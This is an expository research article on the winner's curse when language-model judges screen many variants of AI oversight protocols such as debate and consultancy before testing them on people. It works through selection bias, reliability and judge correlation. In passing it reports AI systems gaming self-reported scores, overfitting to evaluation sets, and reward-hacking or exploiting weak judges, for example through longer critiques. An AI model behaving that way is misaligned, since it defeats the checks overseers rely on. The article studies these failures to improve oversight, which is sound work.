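# Winner's curse when model judges screen oversight protocols before tests on humans

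## Debate, consultancy and the use of model judges to choose between versions

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do or outperform them at a task. This is already difficult in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true.

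Researchers have responded by designing oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a weaker judge decides whether a stronger AI system's answer is right. Each protocol has many possible versions, and testing them all on people would take years. It is much faster to score every version with a language model as the judge, then test only the highest-scoring one on people. But the top score in a large batch partly reflects luck and the quirks of the model judge, so it tends to exaggerate how far the winning version will outperform the others when people are the judges.

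### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the agents chose to pursue, not a full list of considerations about either place.

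The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and researchers are still running experiments to answer it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind's oversight researchers put most of their effort into various forms of debate, in work they have not yet published.

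Many of the experiments use reading questions. The debaters have read a story and the judge has not, which creates a gap in knowledge without a superhuman AI. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters in length and let debaters reveal short extracts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were verbatim. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turns back, and the possible answers are that fuel ran low or that she received a letter from home. One debater argues for the fuel and quotes the engineer reading out the gauge, while the other argues for the letter and quotes the captain folding it away. The first debater then quotes a later passage showing that the letter arrived after the ship had turned. The judge, who has seen perhaps four sentences of the story, chooses the fuel.

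Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, with no opponent. A single expert, the consultant, is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer and argues for it while the judge asks questions. A consultant assigned the letter would quote the captain folding it and dwell on her distress. If the judge asked about fuel, the consultant could change the subject, and no opponent would be there to quote the engineer's line. Consultancy does seem to fail this way. In the sessions with human consultants, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved a failure to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

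Both protocols are usually measured by judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. With human experts, judges reached 84% in debates and 74% in consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says later experiments found the same ordering with both human and model judges, provided the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. It omits an exception. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with OpenAI's GPT-4, judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, which is no detectable difference. Consultancy is also deliberately harsh, since it forces dishonesty half the time, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that it is probably a weak baseline.

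### How one protocol becomes dozens of variants

"Debate" refers to a family of protocols that differ in how long the debate lasts, how much each side may write, which model argues and what instructions that model receives. Michael and colleagues let the judge stop at any time, with a small points penalty for each extra round, and capped a debater's turn at 750 characters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds and the limit at 150 words per argument. They also had the debater model write up to sixteen candidate arguments for each turn and kept the most persuasive, which is called best-of-N sampling.

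A variant is one version of a protocol with all of these choices specified. Even ordinary choices produce many variants. A team that tries two prompts, two numbers of rounds, two word limits, speaking in turn or simultaneously, best-of-four sampling or none, and three debater models already has 96. Variants can also differ more radically. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a format in which one model proposes an answer and a critic may agree or disagree with it, and they also try this format without rebuttals.

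It is unclear how much these choices matter. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judge accuracy changed little when they cut debates from three rounds to one, dropped best-of-four sampling, or switched between simultaneous and sequential turns. (They also tried giving the judge worked examples and asking it to reason step by step, but those settings have no direct counterpart when a person judges.) But Elasky and colleagues found that wording can matter a good deal. On competitive programming problems, with one pair of models, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points of macro-F1 under their main prompt and by 7.3 points under a simpler one. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers.

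Perhaps prompts matter and turn order doesn't, but two studies with different tasks and models can't settle it. Most of the 96 variants may be about equally good, which is a problem for anyone choosing between them, because their scores would still differ and one would still come top.

### Screening with a model judge

A model judge is a language model that stands in for a human judge. On a reading question, it receives the question, the two answers and the debate transcript, but not the story, and returns a verdict. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human judgements could decide most debates, and researchers could check the model by showing the same debates to people.

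Later, Kenton and colleagues likewise said they used language models in place of people "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Their study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million calls to language models. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, says of evaluation in general that expert human ratings are costly and hard to scale, while a language model's ratings are quick and cheap.

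Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies with 19 participants between February and August 2023. The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is based on 250 of those sessions and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Testing 96 variants on only 100 questions each would take 9,600 judgements, more than twenty times the number of sessions they collected. Most differences between those variants would presumably be smaller than ten points.

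Human judges also remember earlier debates, so someone who has judged one about the captain's letter already knows part of the story when judging another about it. Michael and colleagues therefore let each participant judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues used each story only once in their human experiments, which limited them to 200 questions for people, compared with 691 for model judges. A model judge can start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so a team can test all 96 variants on the same questions and no variant gains from an easier set.

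Michael and colleagues mention in a footnote that their stories are in the public domain and that GPT-4's training data probably included them. Even a model judge that retains nothing from the previous debate may therefore have learned how the story ends during training.

Put together, the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the variants, by writing down every combination of settings worth trying.
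2. Score each variant with a model judge on a common set of questions.
3. Pick the variant with the highest score, or the top few, and drop the rest.
4. Test what is left on human judges.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the screening stage, and a variant that passes both is a finalist. Step 4 counts as a confirmation stage only if its questions and other material were not used to choose the finalists. Not every study reaches step 4. Kenton and colleagues used model judges throughout and list the absence of people among their limitations.

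### Why the winner still needs a human test

Researchers study these protocols largely because they hope people will one day use them to supervise more capable systems. Kenton and colleagues see a key uncertainty in whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of such systems, and a model judge's score cannot resolve it.

A screening score depends on the judge as well as the protocol. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, attributed their team's disappointing debate results to the judging. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good, but the models were "not very good at judging debates", and the team had begun training model judges to be better proxies for human ones. If they were right, screening can discard a variant that would have helped people, because the model judge could not use it.

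Elasky and colleagues describe one way this happens. In two of their five pairings of debater and judge, debate was no better than consultancy. In transcripts from those pairings, the judge checked the proposed answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection without verifying it. In the other three pairings, the judge checked the objections, and debate helped. The critics in the two failing pairings were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge's behaviour is only part of the explanation. Still, a ranking of protocols made with one judge may not hold with another, especially if the new judge is a person.

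Model judges can also be biased. Khan and colleagues found strong biases in theirs, and took precautions against their favouring longer arguments or arguments in a particular position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how often each of eight model judges reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The more accurate judges did so less often, but reversals did not disappear. A variant that happens to suit such a bias gains points that a human judge has no reason to award.

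### The winner's curse

Even if the model judge had no biases and agreed with people about everything, the top score would still be too high on average. Each variant's score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. It will sometimes be higher than the variant's true accuracy because the debater model happened to produce good arguments in that run, or because the questions happened to suit that prompt. Other scores will be too low by chance. Picking the highest score favours variants whose scores were too high.

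According to AAPG Explorer, the name for this problem, "winner's curse", first appeared in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Several companies bid for the right to drill a tract of land, and none of them knows how much oil it holds. Even if their estimates are right on average, the highest bidder tends to be a company that has overestimated. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later paper that built a formal model of this hypothesis, found that it held much more generally. Thaler (1988) suggests trying it on a class of students by auctioning a jar of coins. He predicts that the average bid will very probably fall well short of the jar's value and that the winning bid will exceed it.

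The winner's curse can occur without rival bidders. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extends the idea from auctions to ordinary decisions, in which one analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Because the estimates contain errors, an analyst who takes them at face value should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated. Screening protocols is closer to this case than to an auction, since one research team produces all the scores. Here the winner's curse is the expected amount by which the selected variant's observed score exceeds its true score.

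Scoring each variant on more questions reduces the role of luck but not the model judge's biases, which carry over from question to question and need a different remedy. The winner's curse may also not show in the raw accuracy figures. If people are better judges than the model, as Khan and colleagues found, a finalist's accuracy can rise in the human test even as most of its lead over the other variants disappears.

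## Why the highest model-judge score is too high

A screening score can be split into two parts:

screening score = true accuracy + sampling error

True accuracy is the share of questions the same model judge would get right if the team ran the variant on an unlimited supply of similar questions. It therefore includes the effect of the judge's biases, and how far it carries over to people is a separate problem. Sampling error comes from chance in which questions were used and which arguments the debaters made in that run.

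For a variant that someone names in advance, the errors average to zero. Their typical size is the standard error, which for a judge with accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.2 points with 400.

### When every variant is equally good

Suppose a team writes 20 variants of debate, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and runs each one on its own set of 400 questions. Most of the scores fall between 71% and 79%, and the highest is about 79% on average. The winner seems to beat the average by four points, although it is no better than the other nineteen. If the team repeated the exercise, the top score would again be about 79%, but it would belong to a different variant nineteen times out of twenty.

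*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same problem for social scientists who compare prompts for labelling texts. It also explains that they can overfit even when they change only the instructions and leave the model's weights fixed, because the bias comes from choosing a prompt with the same data used to measure its performance.

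The bias doesn't depend on the variants being equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the variant with the top score and B the truly best variant. They may be the same variant.

1. W's score is at least as high as B's, because W came top.
2. W's true accuracy is no higher than B's, because B is the best.
3. So W's error (its score minus its true accuracy) is at least as large as B's error.
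4. B was the best variant before anyone saw a score, so its error averages zero. W's error must therefore average zero or more.

The argument works for errors of any shape, provided that each variant's score is right on average.

### How the bias grows with the number of variants

When the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the top score exceeds the truth on average by the standard error times a number that depends only on K, the number of variants. If the errors are normally distributed, this number, m(K), is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

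The chance that all K draws fall below some value z is Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

m(K) = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all values of z. A computer can evaluate this easily. The result is 0.56 for two variants, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

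Going from 10 variants to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. Growth is slow because high values on a bell curve become rare quickly. About one draw in 20 exceeds 1.64, one in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, so each step up takes many more draws than the last.

Textbooks often approximate m(K) by √(2 ln K). Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, caution that this holds only for large K. For four variants, the approximation gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03. For 100 variants, it is still about a fifth too high.

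Testing fewer variants is therefore a weak remedy. Cutting the list from 100 to 10 reduces the bias by about 40% but means dropping 90 ideas, whereas quadrupling the number of questions halves the bias.

### When some variants really are better

The bias shrinks when the variants differ in quality, because the best variant is then more likely to get the top score. Smith and Winkler illustrated this by simulating three options with evenly spaced true values. The figures here come from their 2007 correction, which fixed an error in the original simulation. With a gap of one standard error between neighbouring options, an analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average (the original paper gave 0.22). The gap has to reach three standard errors for the bias to fall to 0.07.

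With more than a handful of variants, it is easier to describe their differences with a single number. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of true accuracy across the variants, and let σ (sigma) be the standard error of each score. If the errors have nothing to do with the true differences, the variance of the scores is τ² + σ². Reliability is the share of that variance that comes from true differences:

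R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A reliability of 0 means the ranking is pure noise, and a reliability of 1 means it is exactly right.

Reliability also determines how much of a variant's lead to believe. The best straight-line prediction of true accuracy from a score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance is τ², since only the true part of the score moves with the truth, and the variance is τ² + σ². The slope is therefore R, and

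expected true lead = R × observed lead

where both leads are distances above the average variant. If R is 0.5, a variant that scored four points above average is probably about two points better than average, and its score on new questions should fall by about two points. A variant that scored four points below average should rise by two. This is regression to the mean.

The same formula applies to the winner as long as the errors are independent, because the other variants' scores then add no information about its luck beyond its own score. The winner's score has the largest expected overestimate because its observed lead is the largest. Its expected lead over the average is m(K) × √(τ² + σ²). A share R of that is real, and the remaining share, 1 − R, is the winner's curse.

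### A worked example

This example uses assumed values chosen to be plausible. A team screens 20 variants, each on its own set of 400 questions. The average accuracy is 75%, and the true spread between variants, τ, is 2 points.

The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.2²), or about 2.9 points. The winner is expected to score 1.87 standard deviations above average, which is 5.5 points above it, at 80.5%. Reliability is 0.46, so the winner's expected true lead is 2.5 points and the other 3.0 points are luck. If the team ran the winner on 400 new questions with the same model judge, it should expect a score of about 77.5%.

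If the team has only 128 questions per variant, the number that Kenton and colleagues used for each task, the standard error rises to 3.8 points and reliability falls to 0.21. The winner's apparent lead over the average grows to 8.1 points, but its expected true lead shrinks to 1.7 points.

Screening is still worthwhile. With 400 questions, the winner's expected true lead over the average variant is 2.5 points, compared with zero for a variant picked at random. But the truly best of the 20 variants should be about 3.7 points above average, so the team can expect to lose about 1.2 points by sometimes picking the wrong one.

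Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this loss regret and distinguish it from two kinds of winner's curse. The selective winner's curse, which is the winner's score minus its own true value, is 3.0 points here. The global winner's curse, which is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option, is 1.8 points. The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. The selective curse matters more for a team about to test its winner on people, because the test will measure only the variant the team picked.

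The arithmetic is standard, but it assumes that differences between variants follow a bell curve, and real differences may not. Hu and Tang tested the formula in a setting close to protocol screening. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, with four rewrites per round. They then scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items that had not been used to choose between rewrites. They split those items into two parts, picked each round's best rewrite on one part and measured its lead again on the other.

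The bell-curve formula predicted what share of its measured lead the winner would keep, with an average error of 0.06 across nine combinations of model, task and software and between 8 and 256 items for selection. With 16 items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead. The formula probably transfers to oversight protocols, but the percentages don't, because the candidates were instructions for solving tasks, with no debaters and no judge.

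### Why all the variants should face the same questions

In the example, each variant had its own questions, so some variants got easier sets than others. If all 20 variants answer the same 400 questions, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't change which variant scores highest.

The sampling error has a part that all variants share and a part specific to each one. If the errors of any two variants have correlation r, the shared part makes up a fraction r of the error variance σ². Only the specific part affects the ranking, so its variance, (1 − r)σ², replaces σ² in the formula for reliability.

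Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler that shows why correlated errors reduce the winner's curse. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst will pick an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

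Suppose the errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.5. Without any extra debates, the variant-specific error falls to 1.5 points and reliability rises to 0.63. The winner's apparent lead drops from 5.5 points to 4.7, while its expected true lead rises from 2.5 to 3.0, so the part of the lead due to luck falls from 3.0 points to 1.7.

The correlation depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the judge always gets half the questions right and guesses at the other half, average accuracy is 75% and the correlation between equally good variants is one third. The correlation is higher with a wider mixture of easy and hard questions, and zero when all questions are equally difficult. A team can calculate it from the question-by-question results. As Hu and Tang do with their rewrites, the team can subtract one variant's result from another's on each question and halve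 the variance of those differences. Dividing by the number of questions then gives the variant-specific error variance directly.

Sharing questions makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the estimate of the winner's accuracy more precise. The shared error still moves every score up or down by about 1.5 points in this example. A question set that happens to be easy could make all 20 variants look better than they are.

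### How large is the true spread in practice?

The results so far depend on τ, and the 2 points in the example were a guess. This table repeats the calculation for different values of τ, with 20 variants on 400 separate questions each. Leads and luck are in percentage points.

| True spread (τ) | Reliability | Apparent lead | Expected true lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
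| 1 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 |

The apparent lead hardly changes between the first two rows, so a team whose winner is 4.5 points ahead could have found a slightly better protocol or could have 20 identical ones.

None of the debate studies discussed here estimates τ, but several compare settings that a team might vary. Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2024, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and found that the number of turns, their order and best-of-four sampling made little difference to judge accuracy across nine tasks. The sampling did seem to make debaters win more often.

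These results suggest that τ is small, at least for settings of this kind, but they can't show how small. With 128 questions and accuracy around 75%, the difference between two settings on one task has a standard error of about 5 points if the errors are independent. Pooling all nine tasks reduces it to about 1.8 points. Variants with a true spread of 2 points could easily have produced the same null results.

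Arcadia Alignment, a research group, recently tried much heavier optimisation. In its experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies before a weaker model judges. For each question the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. It could then compare an ordinary critic with one that picks, from ten critiques, the one that most lowers the judge's confidence in the solution.

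Adding a critic generally improved results. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Picking the best of ten critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference overall. A better critic did help on some programming problems, usually by finding an input on which the proposed program failed. The main analysis covers only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect small gains. It also measured how often the proposer's selected solution was correct, rather than judge accuracy.

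Elasky and colleagues did measure the judge's performance, and dropping the rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference. But they also found that changing the prompt roughly halved debate's advantage over consultancy for one pair of models. This second finding is the best evidence here for a large spread, but it concerns the gap between two protocols, and the new prompt could have narrowed that gap either by improving consultancy or by weakening debate.

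A single estimate of τ from this evidence would be overconfident. τ may well be below 1 point when variants differ only in turn order or sampling, and larger when they differ in whether a critic takes part or which model argues. In the first case, most of any winner's lead is noise.

A team can also estimate τ from its own screening results by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores. In the running example, 8.7 minus 4.7 is 4, and the square root gives an estimated τ of 2 points. With only twenty variants, this estimate is imprecise. The 8.7 has a standard error of about 2.8, so estimates of τ anywhere from 1.1 to 2.6 points would be unsurprising.

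A few broken variants can also distort the estimate. Suppose two of the 20 prompts confuse the debaters so badly that accuracy collapses. The variance of the scores rises sharply, which makes reliability look excellent, but the screening is no better at separating the good variants from each other. Hu and Tang ran into this problem when occasional rewrites failed catastrophically and the bell-curve formula overstated reliability. It makes sense to set such failures aside before estimating τ.

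### When research agents write the variants

Language models can also write the variants, and an agent can produce several hundred with little human effort. Suppose an agent writes 200 variants with the same true spread as the 20 in the running example, and the team again runs each on 400 separate questions. The winner's apparent lead rises from 5.5 points to 8.1, and its expected true lead rises from 2.5 to 3.7. Running ten times as many debates therefore adds 1.2 points of real accuracy, and the other 1.4 points of the rise in apparent lead are luck.

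If the budget stays at 8,000 debates, testing more variants can lead to a worse choice. With 100 variants on 80 questions each, the winner appears 13.1 points above average, but its expected true lead is 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the original 20 variants.

An agent's variants are also often near-copies of each other, and near-copies raise the expected maximum score less than the same number of unrelated variants would. Suppose the 200 variants are 20 designs in ten wordings each, and the scores of any two wordings of a design have a correlation of 0.9. The expected maximum is then about 2.3 standard deviations, roughly what 55 unrelated variants would give, compared with 2.75 for 200 unrelated variants.

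In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), machine-learning engineering agents chose between independent attempts by their own validation scores. The attempt they chose ranked 6.8 percentile points below the one that did best on the real test. The paper suggests, but does not test, that this gap grows with the number of different validation methods in the pool rather than the number of submissions.

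Near-copies still inflate the highest score if a team treats them as separate candidates. If each of the same 20 designs has ten wordings that make no difference, and every wording gets its own 400 questions, the highest of the 200 scores will be nearly 8 points above average, but only about 3 of those points will be real. If the team instead uses the same debates but averages the ten scores for each design and picks the best design, the winner's lead is 3.9 points, of which 3.5 are real. Near-copies are useful as repeat measurements, but a team loses that benefit if it keeps only the highest score.

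The formula for m(K) also assumes that all the variants exist before anyone scores them. An agent usually reads the scores and writes its next variants in response, so its variants can gradually fit the particular questions in the set. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of benchmarks for AI agents that operate computers, a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. It tried 34 methods and saw how well each one worked on six models. Its prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is limited evidence, but the agent had clearly overfitted to the six models.

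*AIRA_2* (2026) finds the same weakness in agents that enter machine-learning competitions. It cites earlier experiments in which picking the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap comes partly from using the same validation set to guide the search and pick the final entry, so overfitting increases as the search gets longer. It also comes partly from agents gaming their self-reported scores.

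Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a program's instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the reported gain on a question-sorting task was 38.8 points, but the gain on held-out items was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. So a badly inflated score can come with a real improvement or almost none. With 256 validation items, reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

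Long searches don't always inflate the highest score by much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) observes that the gap between validation and true performance tends to stay small in ordinary machine-learning research, although an agent that queries the same data many times could in principle make it large. The size of the validation set probably explains part of this. In Hu and Tang's rewriting loops, which reused one set of items for up to 20 rounds, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

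## How much of a model-judge gain carries over to people

In the running example, the winner's expected true lead of 2.5 points is its lead with the model judge, and it may not hold with human judges. A screening lead therefore shrinks twice by the time people are tested, first because part of it was luck and again because part of it was specific to the model judge.

### The expected human lead

The judge correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation across variants between true accuracy with the model judge and true accuracy with human judges. Model and human judges rank the variants identically if ρ is 1, while screening scores don't help predict accuracy with human judges if ρ is 0. If ρ is negative, the variant that wins the screening would tend to be worse than average with human judges.

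Let M be a variant's true accuracy with the model judge and H its true accuracy with human judges. Its screening score S is M plus sampling error. Across variants, M has standard deviation τ, as before, and H has standard deviation τ_H.

1. The sampling error has nothing to do with H, so S and H have the same covariance as M and H, which is ρ × τ × τ_H.
2. The standard deviation of S is √(τ² + σ²), which equals τ/√R.
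3. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives a correlation between S and H of ρ × √R.
4. The best straight-line prediction for a variant that scores z standard deviations above average is therefore a human lead of ρ × √R × τ_H × z.
5. The winner scores m(K) standard deviations above average, on average.

So

expected human lead of the winner = ρ × τ_H × √R × m(K)

where the lead is the winner's distance above the average variant when people judge both.

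Assume that ρ is 0.5 and that τ_H is 2 points, the same as the spread with the model judge. With 20 variants on 400 questions each, the expected lead with people is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.68 × 1.87, or about 1.3 points, compared with an apparent lead of 5.5 points with the model judge.

The missing 4.2 points have two sources. Luck accounts for 3.0 of them, as before. The remaining 2.5 points of the apparent lead are real for the model judge, but with ρ at 0.5 and equal spreads, only half of that, about 1.3 points, should carry over to people. The other half reflects preferences specific to the model judge and accounts for the rest of the missing points. A human test as large as Michael and colleagues' could easily miss a lead of 1.3 points.

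The formula also depends on τ_H. If people do about equally well with every variant, they gain little from even perfect screening.

### Why more screening questions can't replace a better judge

Adding questions raises R but doesn't change ρ, because ρ compares true accuracies, which are the accuracies over unlimited questions. This table repeats the calculation for 20 variants with τ and τ_H both set to 2 points. All leads are in percentage points.

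| Questions per variant | Reliability | Apparent lead | True lead, model judge | Human lead if ρ = 0.5 | Human lead if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.21 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.46 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

With a judge whose ρ is 0.5, the expected human lead can never exceed 1.9 points, but 400 questions per variant are enough to exceed that when ρ is 0.8.

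Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to a product. The outcome they care about, such as whether users are still visiting months later, takes too long to measure, so they choose between changes using a proxy metric that moves sooner. In protocol screening, the model judge's score is the proxy and human accuracy is the outcome. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome. It shows that this equals the correlation between the two true effects, divided by √(1 + noise variance / true variance of the proxy). That divisor is 1/√R, so the paper's measure is ρ × √R.

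They conclude that no proxy is best at every sample size. A proxy with little noise works better in small experiments, while large ones call for a proxy that tracks the outcome closely. The same applies to model judges that differ in price. Suppose judge A has a ρ of 0.6 and costs four times as much per question as judge B, which has a ρ of 0.5. On a budget that buys 400 questions per variant from A or 1,600 from B, the expected human lead is 1.5 points with A and 1.6 with B. With ten times the budget, it is 2.1 points with A and 1.8 with B. A team that can afford a lot of screening should therefore spend some of the money on a judge that resembles people more closely.

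### Offsets, tastes and exploits

Some differences between people and a model judge don't lower ρ. If people beat the model by eight points on every variant, the order of the variants stays the same and the model judge picks just as well. But this offset can hide a disappointing result. In the running example, the average variant would reach 83% with people and the winner about 84.3%. A team that compares only the winner's 84.3% with its screening score of 80.5% sees a rise of nearly four points. It can't see that most of the winner's lead has gone unless it also tests an ordinary variant on people.

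Taste is more damaging because its effect differs from variant to variant. A prompt that tells debaters to number their points may help a model judge follow the argument but make no difference to a person. Position bias can have a similar effect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. The debaters in that experiment wrote simultaneously, whereas an earlier study by some of the same researchers found a bias towards the second speaker in sequential debates. A comparison of simultaneous and sequential variants can therefore partly measure how each format interacts with the judge's position bias. Showing every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did,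 stops the bias from favouring one answer, but the bias still lowers the judge's accuracy.

People have biases of their own, which lower ρ just as much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from a GPT-4 model and told them the model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, participants checked the answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, participants who first read arguments for both answers did better on questions where the model was wrong, though not overall. A variant that reveals the AI system's preferred answer early might therefore do more harm with people than with a model judge, but neither study tested that comparison.

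The formula fails when a variant exploits a weakness in the model judge. It assumes that H rises linearly with S, and an exploit breaks that pattern at the top of the ranking, where the winner comes from. Suppose 19 of the 20 variants are ordinary and the last one uses a trick that raises the model judge's true accuracy eight points above average but doesn't help human judges. With 400 questions per variant, that variant wins more than four times in five. With 1,600 questions, there is less noise, so it wins almost every time and the extra screening makes the human result worse.

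In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solution. The reward kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the solutions were correct fell steadily. When a critic also argued against each solution, that correlation held up for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there.

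The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words fixed this. The experiment involved no people, and its correlation is between verdicts and correct answers, so it isn't ρ. Training also searches far harder for weaknesses in the judge than a team does when choosing among 20 handwritten prompts. An agent that reads the scores and rewrites its variants for hundreds of rounds is somewhere in between, and a value of ρ measured on ordinary variants may be too high for the agent's variants.

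### Debates judged by both people and models

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people and models respond alike to the same protocols. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three rounds of up to 100 words each.

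Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers first asked people a general question about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept the numbers who answered correctly and incorrectly roughly equal. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. More than 40 experiments with model judges produced over 75,000 decisions.

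People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). About 21% of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. In consultancy, accuracy did not change detectably (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate (92 participants) than with consultancy (80 participants), but that difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the evidence that debate helps people comes mainly from the change within the debate group.

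Most model judges gained little or nothing from debate. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team's decision to keep or drop debate would therefore have depended on whether it screened with GPT-5.2 or Gemma.

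These models mostly knew the answers already, so they had little to learn from a debate. To make them more like the human participants, the researchers told half of the model judges to hold a false general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a true one. Accuracy before the debate then fell to about 50%. GPT-4o now gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing.

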